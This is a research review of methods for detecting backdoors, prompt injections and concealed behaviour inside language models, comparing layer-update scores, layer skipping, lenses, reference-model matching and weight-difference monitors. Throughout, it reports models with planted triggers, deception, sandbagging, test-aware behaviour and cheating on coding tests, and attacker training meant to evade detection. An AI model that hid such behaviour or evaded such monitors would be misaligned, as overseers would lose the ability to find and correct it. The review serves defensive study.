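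The detection rates are strong evidence that triggered prompts produce unusual updates in these models, but weaker evidence that the backdoor is the cause. The tests cover only two of the four cases in the CROW comparison: a backdoored model with clean text, and the same model with triggered text. A clean model might also process "BadMagic" unusually when the word appears in the middle of a question about databases. The problem is greater for the archaic style, since the calibration prompts are ordinary modern instructions. Running LCF on a clean model with the same triggered prompts would show how much of the score comes from the wording. LCF flags many jailbreak prompts in models without any backdoor, so unusual input alone can cause a detection.

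### Where the signal is strongest

Min and colleagues also measured how well each layer's score separates triggered from clean prompts on its own. They divided every model into three bands of equal depth and averaged the AUC within each band:

| Model | Early AUC | Middle AUC | Late AUC | Best layer is early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
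| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

The last column counts combinations of trigger and behaviour. In Gemma-2, scores from the early layers are hardly better than guessing, while those from the late layers separate the prompts almost perfectly. The signal is more spread out in Llama-3, where the middle layers are nearly as informative as the late ones.

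The best layer depends on the planted behaviour as well as the trigger. In Llama-3, with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the best layer was 28 for the insult and 3 for the refusal. These differences may exaggerate how far the signal moves, because if several layers separate the prompts almost perfectly, a few prompts can decide which layer ranks first.

A late signal may reflect the answer that the model is about to give. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's state, and both planted behaviours have nearly fixed opening words. An answer that begins with "You are stupid!" needs different late updates from one that explains databases. Similarly, the last MLP in Gaperon produced the French words after earlier layers had recognised the trigger. If the late signal does reflect the coming answer, a justified refusal would look much like a planted one in these layers.

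To test whether combining all layers was worthwhile, Min and colleagues built a version of LCF that uses only the third-from-last layer. The figures again show the share of triggered prompts that went unflagged, over all 14 combinations:

| Model | One late layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% |

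The single-layer version was slightly better on Gemma-2, where the signal is concentrated near the end, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts on all four models. Its main weakness was that it could miss most triggered prompts. For the refusal backdoor with "Discussing OpenAI" in Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 70% of them, while the full method caught them all.

The reverse happened with the combined trigger in Llama-3, where the full method missed 30% and the single layer only 0.5%. Combining layers can dilute a signal that is clear in one of them. If the scores of 32 layers are independent and normally distributed, D² averages 32 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 8. Raising one layer's score from 0 to 3 adds 9 to D², barely more than one standard deviation. If that layer were used alone, a score of 3 would exceed almost any reasonable threshold.

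Labelled examples can recover some of this loss. Min and colleagues trained a small neural network on the layer scores of Llama-3, using triggered prompts from some attacks, and tested it on the others. This lowered the miss rate from 9.4% to 5.6%. A defender without triggered prompts can't train such a classifier or find out which single layer to watch, so using all layers is safer, even though it sometimes hides a clear signal.

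## Detectors that use layer skipping, lenses or a second model

LCF scores how unusual a layer's update is, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on that update. The detector in *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) tests this by skipping each layer in turn for every incoming prompt.

### Skipping layers prompt by prompt

LLMScan first runs the model normally and records the score of the first output token. It then reruns the prompt once per layer, each time with that layer skipped:

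effect of layer l = normal score − score without layer l

If the score is normally 12 and falls to 9 without layer 20, the effect of layer 20 is 3. A model with 32 layers gives 32 such effects per prompt.

These numbers can reflect a branch spread over many layers. In the earlier example with fourteen small steps towards French, no single skip changes the language of the answer, but each one slightly lowers the French word's score, and LLMScan records all fourteen drops. These drops alone don't show that anything is wrong, because a harmless translation request could produce a similar pattern. LLMScan therefore needs labelled examples of normal and unwanted behaviour.

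It also measures the influence of each token in the prompt by replacing the tokens with a dash, one at a time, and recording how much the attention scores of a few selected heads change. Five statistics, such as the mean and the range, summarise these effects for the whole prompt. A small neural network then learns to classify prompts from the layer effects and the five statistics.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Mistral models with five kinds of backdoor, and the AUC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. Classifiers they trained on layer effects alone scored 0.90 on average across the backdoors, while those trained on token effects alone scored 0.81. The gap was widest for the one-word trigger "BadMagic", where layer effects scored 0.87 to 0.96 and token effects only 0.67 to 0.70. This may be because a single influential word hardly changes statistics taken over a whole prompt.

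The training and test prompts came from the same attacks, so these scores are weak evidence that the classifier would detect unknown triggers. The classifier may also have learned to detect something simpler than a backdoor. For example, a compliant answer might begin with "Sure" and a refusal with "I", and the scores of these two words may depend on different layers even without a trigger. In the tests on lying, the model lied because the prompt told it to, so the classifier could also have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie.

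Min and colleagues compared LLMScan with LCF on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on plain harmful requests as a control. Across four models, LLMScan's AUC ranged from 0.98 to 1.00 and LCF's from 0.65 to 1.00. The difference was largest on the plain harmful requests, where LLMScan reached 0.99 and LCF 0.65 on Llama-3-8B. But safety-trained models usually refuse such requests, so LLMScan's high score on them probably reflects the topic of the prompts more than any misbehaviour.

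LLMScan is also slow. For each prompt, a 48-layer model needs one normal pass, 48 passes with a layer skipped and up to 64 with a token replaced, for a total of up to 113. The four models needed 65 to 113 passes per prompt. A scan took 11 to 25 seconds on an older GPU and 4.7 seconds for the 48-layer model on a newer one. LCF needs no passes beyond the normal one.

### Following the prediction through the layers

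A lens takes much less compute, because it gives a prediction from every layer in a single pass. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to look for prompt injections, which are text meant to make a model disregard its other instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer.

They recorded the log probability of every possible answer at each layer, so a question with four options would give 144 numbers in a 36-layer model. They passed these numbers to two standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. The first, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The second, the local outlier factor, compares how densely packed the data is around a point with how densely packed it is around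 that point's neighbours.

For comparison, they measured how far the full state at one middle layer was from the states of normal prompts. The table gives the AUC, using the better of the two outlier detectors for each lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
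| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens generally worked best when the injection strongly affected the answers. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 67% to zero, and detection was perfect. On SciQ, which has science questions, accuracy fell only from 96% to 63%, and the tuned lens did little better than guessing. This makes sense for a method that follows the answer, since an injection that doesn't affect the answer may also leave the sequence of predictions unchanged. MC TACO is an exception, where the injection badly damaged performance but the lens still reached only 0.74.

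Most of these results did not require the sequence of predictions, since the method using a single middle layer did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because the lens covers all layers but keeps only a few numbers from each, while the other method keeps the whole state of one layer. The test is fairly easy, because every injected prompt contains almost the same sentence. The lens method also needs a list of possible answers, which an open-ended conversation doesn't provide.

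Min and colleagues later tested LCF on newer models. It caught every plain-text instruction injected into emails and questions about code, but it also flagged 13 to 19% of clean prompts.

Other detectors also use states within single layers. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce hidden state forensics, which trains a classifier on how strongly and how widely neurons respond in selected layers. It averaged 92% accuracy on backdoors. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) compares consecutive layers by plotting each coordinate's value in one layer against its value in the next, but mainly to describe how injected instructions change a model's processing. In Mistral 7B, a linear classifier could identify prompts with such instructions from one layer's states alone, with at least 99.5% accuracy at each of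 five layers. Both this classifier and hidden state forensics learned from labelled examples, which a defender facing an unknown trigger would lack.

### Matching a reference model to the suspect

The detectors described so far compare a prompt with other prompts, so they can mistake an unusual topic for a hidden behaviour. With a second model, a detector can compare how the two models process the same prompt. The simplest method subtracts the base model's state from that of its fine-tuned copy and flags large differences.

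Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried this on five models with backdoors that made them accept harmful requests. They used the middle layer and set the threshold so that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded it. This caught 12% to 97% of triggered requests, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without a trigger, and in three of the five models it flagged those more often than the triggered ones. Safety training and poisoning had both changed how the models processed harmful requests, and the length of the difference did not distinguish the two effects.

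Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, add a training step to remove the harmless part of the difference. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the reference, and run about 10,000 harmless prompts through the suspect model. They then train the reference to reproduce the suspect's states. If h(l) is the suspect's state at the last token and r(l) the reference's, training minimises

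matching loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖r(l) − h(l)‖²

where the sum runs over all layers. The suspect itself does not change. Afterwards, each new prompt gets the score

score = Σ [1 − cos(r(l), h(l))]

or, in another version, the sum of the distances between the two states.

The method relies on the trigger being absent from the harmless prompts, which is also what keeps a backdoor hidden. The reference then has no examples from which to learn the triggered behaviour, so it should agree with the suspect on ordinary text and disagree when the trigger appears. Coordinates in separately trained models don't correspond, but training addresses this by pushing the reference to use the suspect's coordinates.

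This comparison targets conditional behaviour more directly than layer differences do. If both models make the same sharp change on a harmless prompt, the change cancels out, but the differences created by a gradual branch accumulate across layers. If the suspect takes the twelve half-unit steps towards French from the earlier example while the reference continues in English, the distances between their states at those layers sum to 39. A signal that passes unchanged through the middle layers, as the trigger signal in Gaperon largely seems to, would also add to the total at every layer it passes through.

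The cancellation depends on how well the reference generalises. For example, if the harmless prompts contain no legal documents, the reference may fail to reproduce how the suspect model processes a contract, and the contract will score highly even if it contains no trigger. A hidden behaviour that both models share will also cancel out, so the reference has to be clean.

### What activation matching finds and misses

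Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. For six of these models, the table shows how many standard deviations above ordinary prompts other prompts scored. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

| Suspect | Condition | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, backdoor | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
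| Qwen2.5, backdoor | The user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy view | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | A fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, jailbreak backdoor | A memorised string at the end | 95 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, deliberate underperformance | A password that restores its ability | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek, possible censorship | Sensitive political topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

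The Llama 2 backdoor in the table is one of the five that Zhong and Raghunathan tested. Subtracting the base model's state caught only 20% of its triggered requests and flagged 70% of untriggered harmful ones. With a matched reference, the triggered prompts scored far above the near misses. The two tests used different prompts and reference models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the matching alone.

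High scores for near misses would be false alarms in a live monitor, but they are useful in an audit because they let someone who doesn't know the trigger approach it gradually. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but together they hint at its condition.

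This search works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic is close to it. The method can still flag the string if it appears in a prompt, and it may show that the model handles harmful requests unusually, but it will not help an auditor find the string.

The weakest results concern censorship. In DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The signal was clearer in Qwen2.5, but the comparison was between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so it cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the method ranked the single relevant group first, but almost all of that model's extra training concerned grading, and ordinary training on grading might have produced the same difference.

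The choice of prompts may also have helped. Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. The same model judged which groups were relevant.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the original one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Their results support a weaker conclusion. In one setting, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st out of 518 while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, a trade some attackers would accept. Stronger pressure to stay close to the original model pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

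Each audit requires training a full reference model, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning. Scoring a prompt then requires a pass through both models. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a behaviour whose condition arises while the model is writing its answer.

### Reading the changes from the weights

Instead of training a reference to expose what fine-tuning changed, one can read the change from the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan call their method WeightWatch. For each matrix that writes the output of attention or an MLP into the residual stream, they compute

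ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which this change most affects the layer's output. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions for each of the two matrices in each layer, so a 32-layer model has 1,280. For each prompt, it measures how closely the model's states align with each direction, and it records the highest and lowest values so far. If a prompt produces a value outside any of these ranges, WeightWatch flags the prompt and widens the range.

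The false-positive rate falls as more harmless prompts arrive. If the prompts come in random order, the latest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions and a million prompts, this bound is 0.26%.

In tests on nine backdoor setups, WeightWatch flagged 56 to 100% of triggered prompts by the end of the model's answer, with false-positive rates of about 1% or less. It did best on backdoors planted with LoRA or by poisoning human feedback, and was less reliable when training had changed all the weights. Widening the range after every alarm also weakens detection, since a trigger that has already appeared in the traffic looks more normal the next time. One of the weaker results involved the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were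 common in the calibration text.

WeightWatch needs the exact base model's weights, but not a matched reference model. An attacker could make subtracting the base weights meaningless by shuffling the order of the fine-tuned model's coordinates, although the resulting weight difference would be large enough to reveal the shuffling. WeightWatch also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the base model.

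The table compares these methods with LCF.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | What a high score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | A prompt's layer updates with those of clean prompts | 200 clean prompts of the expected kind | The model processes the prompt unusually |
| LLMScan | The first output token's score with and without each layer, plus the effects of replacing tokens | Labelled examples of each attack; many passes per prompt | The prompt resembles a known attack |
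| Tuned-lens detector | The sequence of answer probabilities with those for normal prompts | A trained lens, normal prompts and a list of possible answers | The answer develops unusually across the layers |
| Activation matching | The suspect's states with those of a matched reference, on the same prompt | A clean reference model, about 10,000 harmless prompts and a training run for each suspect | The suspect does something that the reference did not learn from harmless text |
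| WeightWatch | A prompt's alignment with the directions that fine-tuning changed most | The base model's weights and a large sample of ordinary traffic | The prompt strongly engages something that fine-tuning changed |

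## Can an abrupt shift identify concealed behaviour?

A high LCF score shows that a model has processed a prompt unusually. It would identify concealed behaviour only if harmless prompts rarely produced high scores and hidden branches usually did. Tests of LCF have found exceptions to both.

### Alarms in models without a backdoor

Min and colleagues ran LCF on the original, unpoisoned versions of their four models. The table shows the share of prompts that it flagged.

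| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmful requests framed as a creative exercise | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised nonsense suffix | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests that tell the model to "do anything now" | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

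LCF flagged up to 92% of the plainly harmful requests, even though these contain no trick and the developers intended the models to refuse them.

LCF caught all the instructions inserted into emails and questions about code. These instructions were harmless in themselves, and one was to answer in a simple cipher. Inserted malicious code was sometimes harder to catch. On Llama-3-8B, LCF flagged all of it in emails but only 43% in questions about code, where it looks less out of place.

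In one example, a code question scored 4.24 on Llama-3-8B, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding a cipher instruction raised the score to 16.47, but adding code that would give an outsider control of the computer lowered it to 3.65. On this model, the score seems to depend more on how badly the added text fits its surroundings than on how dangerous it is. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, LCF caught all the malicious code in both settings.

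Min and colleagues see the breadth of these alarms as a strength and present LCF as a general check on a model's health. A chatbot operator may want to stop backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions even without knowing which one caused an alarm. The detection rates support that use, at least for the attacks tested.

They also checked whether LCF responds to longer prompts. Across pairs of original and injected prompts, longer insertions went with smaller increases in the score in all eight combinations of model and setting (correlations from −0.17 to −0.67), so length alone does not explain the alarms. But the check covers only inserted text instructions, all of which tried to change the user's task. Testing whether LCF responds to unusual content would also require inserting harmless sentences of the same length that suit the email.

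An alarm is evidence of a backdoor only if the same prompt is less likely to raise one in a clean model. Suppose LCF flags 99% of prompts containing "BadMagic" in a backdoored model. If it flags 15% of them in a clean copy, an alarm is 6.6 times as likely with the backdoor as without it. If it flags 90% of them in the clean copy, because the word is unusual for both models, the ratio is only 1.1 and the alarm is almost no evidence of a backdoor. Min and colleagues report no test of triggered prompts on clean copies, so the actual ratio is unknown.

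Calibration can also cause false alarms. Because a general baseline does not transfer to email or code, Min and colleagues calibrated LCF separately for each, using 80 prompts per domain. A general assistant may switch between emails, code and legal questions, and if the calibration set lacks one of these, a legitimate change of task can look like an attack.

Some tokens disturb a model even though nobody planted them as triggers. These glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that the model handles badly, often because they rarely appeared in its training text. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that the abnormal internal values they cause cluster in a few key layers that amplify these values. The paper compared attention patterns and MLP values rather than layer updates, but it shows that a disturbance concentrated at certain depths can come from an accident of training.

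### Harmful behaviour without a usable shift

Min and colleagues excluded two cases from their main averages. Both were insult backdoors with a randomly chosen trigger word, one in Llama-3-8B and one in Qwen2.5-14B, and both models also produced insults on clean prompts. LCF missed 77% of triggered prompts in the first and 78% in the second, and even the best single layer had an AUC of 0.67. LCF missed only 7% of triggered prompts for the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B and none in Gemma-2-9B, so the type of trigger doesn't explain the high miss rates.

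The exclusion is defensible if the aim is to find dormant behaviour, since ordinary testing would soon reveal a model that insults people without a trigger. But it points to a limit of LCF, whose baseline comes from the suspect model itself and so includes any misbehaviour that occurs during calibration. If one prompt in 50 meets a trigger condition, about four of 200 calibration prompts would meet it.

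Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that activation matching has the same limit. Their 10,000 training prompts would contain about 200 examples of such a condition, and the reference model could learn the behaviour from them.

LCF also failed to detect wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.57 on Llama-3-8B, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on other TruthfulQA questions, so a mismatch between calibration and test prompts can't explain the failure.

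Errors may make a prompt's scores more uneven across layers without moving them away from their usual average. The evidence is clear in Llama-3-8B (p = 0.0002), borderline in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.06) and absent in Gemma-2-9B.

A wrong answer is not necessarily concealed behaviour, because a model can repeat a misconception from its training text using the same processing that produces correct answers to other questions. The result shows that harmful output doesn't require unusual layer updates, but it is weak evidence about hidden branches.

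Detection also fell for some triggers when Min and colleagues trained the backdoored models to look normal to the score.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a detector that almost never misses a trigger can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Let p be the share of prompts that contain a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

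The table uses a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 15%, close to LCF's results on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Triggered prompts | Real alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 75,000 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 148,500 | about 1 in 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 149,985 | about 1 in 1,500 |

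The first row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, like the one Min and colleagues used. Real traffic to a model with a dormant backdoor would be closer to the last row or contain even fewer triggers.

If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. LCF can't set a threshold for that rate from 200 calibration prompts, because each prompt is 0.5% of the sample. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.26%, WeightWatch's bound after a million prompts, a detector that caught 99% of triggers would produce only about one real alarm in 27.

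The absence of an alarm is more informative. If one prompt in 100 contains a trigger, then out of every 10,000 prompts LCF lets through 8,415 harmless ones and one with a trigger. A prompt that raises no alarm therefore has about a 0.01% chance of containing a trigger, down from 1%. This holds only for backdoors that LCF detects as well as those in its best results. With the 77% miss rate of the excluded Llama-3 model, the chance would fall only to 0.9%.

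Some alarms without a trigger help an operator who also wants to stop other attacks, but they make it harder to find a backdoor. Suppose a million prompts include 100 with a trigger and 10,000 plainly harmful requests. At the rates Min and colleagues measured on clean models, the harmful requests alone would cause 2,700 to 9,200 alarms, compared with 99 from the prompts with a trigger.

An investigator could do better by looking at many alarms together. If a rare phrase occurs in 100 prompts and LCF flags 99 of them, the phrase stands out, because LCF flags only 15% of ordinary text. But other unusual phrases would stand out too. To find out which of them is a trigger, the investigator has to check how the model responds to each phrase, and ideally compare that with how a clean model responds.

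### A more decisive comparison

A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, some containing the trigger. For those prompts, the backdoored copy would be trained to produce the planted behaviour and the clean copy to give ordinary answers. Both copies would see the trigger equally often, so familiarity with it could not explain a difference in their scores.

Each copy would process three kinds of test prompt, after calibration on the same ordinary text. For the English-to-French trigger, they could be:

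| Test prompt | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered text | English text that ends with the Latin trigger | The hidden branch causes the shift |
| Equally unusual harmless text | The same English text with another Latin phrase of the same length | Rare wording causes the shift |
| Legitimate task switch | The same English text with a request to continue in French | The coming change of language causes the shift |

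"Equally unusual" needs a measurement. One option is to choose phrases that the clean copy predicts as poorly as it predicts the trigger.

Let T be the average score on triggered text and U the average on unusual harmless text, with b for the backdoored copy and c for the clean one. Then

backdoor-specific shift = (T_b − T_c) − (U_b − U_c)

Suppose the backdoored copy scores 20 on triggered text and 12 on unusual text, while the clean copy scores 11 on both. The backdoor-specific shift is (20 − 11) − (12 − 11) = 8. If the clean copy instead scored 19 on triggered text, the shift would be zero. A test on the backdoored copy alone can't distinguish these cases because its scores are the same in both.

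The backdoored copy must also score higher on triggered text than on an explicit request for French. A monitor normally has only one copy of the model, so without this difference it could not distinguish a hidden switch to French from a requested one.

A causal test would then replace the unusual part of the triggered prompt's layer updates with the corresponding part from the matched harmless prompt. If this makes the model go back to English, and replacing an equally large part of the updates elsewhere does not, the behaviour depends on what the shift contains. Spreading the same change over more layers would test whether abruptness itself matters.

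Adding the shift to an ordinary prompt is a weaker test, because ordinary language features can switch the model's output language. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without triggers. At layer 15, these contained one feature that made the model continue 91% of normal English prompts in French, and another that made it continue 93% in German. Causing a switch therefore does not show that a feature belongs to the trigger's circuit.

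Existing papers have run most parts of this experiment, but not together:

| Study | Unusual harmless text | Task switches | Clean model | Causal test on internal states | Layer-to-layer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, CROW | No | No | Yes, on triggered text too | No | Yes |
| Min and colleagues, LCF | No | Injected ones, on clean models | Not on triggered text | No | Yes |
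| Kulumba and colleagues | Scrambled triggers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Fake triggers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Antoun and colleagues | No | Translation requests | No | Yes | No |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Near misses | No | A matched reference | No | No |

The CROW paper comes closest in its choice of models. Its clean model remains stable on triggered text, which suggests that strange wording does not fully explain the shift. But this comparison covers only one type of trigger with two planted behaviours in Llama 2 7B, and it does not include equally unusual harmless text.

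The disruptions were also in the early and middle layers, whereas LCF's signal was strongest in the middle and late ones. The two papers use different models and measures, so the results do not necessarily conflict, but it is still unclear in which layers an abrupt shift should appear.

Research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, offers a useful control for unfamiliar text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in a question, but not when "Alice" does. The detector was calibrated on easy questions with "Alice", then tested on whether it could distinguish hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice". Both test sets are harder than the calibration questions, so a detector that responds only to difficulty would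 fail.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many internal measures and scoring rules on models of this kind. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that these detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

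### Concealed behaviour that researchers did not plant

There appears to be no published test of whether abrupt layer updates reveal concealed behaviour that researchers did not plant. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins because they can't readily obtain models that reason deceptively, and they hope that the detectors will also work on problems that arise naturally. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the backdoors researchers build may be easier to find than such problems.

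Political censorship is a partial exception because it exists in released models, whether or not their developers intended it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. The language of the question acts as a condition, so tests in English alone would miss this censorship.

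In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced how sensitive content leads to refusal in Qwen3-8B. Information about the content forms at layers 15 and 16, a head in layer 17 starts the shift towards refusal, and later heads strengthen it. The layer 17 head contributes less than 1% of the direct effect on the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by that measure. Frank identified its role by swapping its activations between sensitive and harmless prompts, which changed the measured difference between the prompts by only about 1%.

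This conditional process begins with a small effect and builds up across layers, so it might not produce a conspicuous jump. We can't be sure, because Frank measured effects on the output rather than the size of the updates, and a component can write a large vector that has little direct effect on the next word.

Removing one head often left the behaviour intact, too. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts after the corresponding head was removed. Removing 26 heads across several layers lowered the number of refusals to 18.

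Concealed behaviour could also depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could distinguish test conversations from real use better than chance. Some apparently relied on format. Llama 3.1 8B's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.49, no better than chance, once format no longer distinguished the two.

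It is also hard to tell whether a model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess their answers, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The models responded to the framing, but the effect was not specific to tests.

There is better evidence that models internally represent the difference between test and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a layer in each of six models where a probe separated the two with an AUC above 0.7. Nayan and colleagues also changed behaviour on three tasks by altering this representation in several layers at once. Random changes did not have this effect.

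Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used probes to find the layer where evaluation awareness is easiest to read. That layer was at 96 and 97% of the depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 2 and 3% in those with 14 and 32 billion.

The early result probably reflects the prompts' wording. By Manek's definitions, the probe performs best at the input to the first of the 14B model's 48 layers, where each token's vector is still its embedding. Manek averages the probe's readings over all tokens, so the average there depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and can't show that the model has recognised a test. Manek notes that finding out whether models use the information would require interventions such as activation patching.

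As with the sudoku model, a change in what probes can decode also does not show how large the layer updates are. Calibration is a further problem when the model may suspect it is being tested. If the calibration prompts look like tests, the detector will learn the model's behaviour under test as normal.

The evidence on deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, has a similar gap. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that research has focused on observable behaviour and on recovering the withheld ability, rather than on what changes inside the model.

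For uninstructed deception, which token is probed may matter more than which layer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct situations with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe separated deceptive from honest cases with 53% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%, and with 93% accuracy on the tokens of the answer.

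LCF reads only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss deception of this kind. It may not, because Luikham tested linear probes rather than layer updates. The state at that token also seems to hold something that affects deception, even though the probe could barely detect it. Luikham derived a direction from the states at that token and subtracted it while the model answered. In a small sample of scenarios where the model had made up false information, this made 86% of the answers honest, compared with 35% when subtracting random directions.
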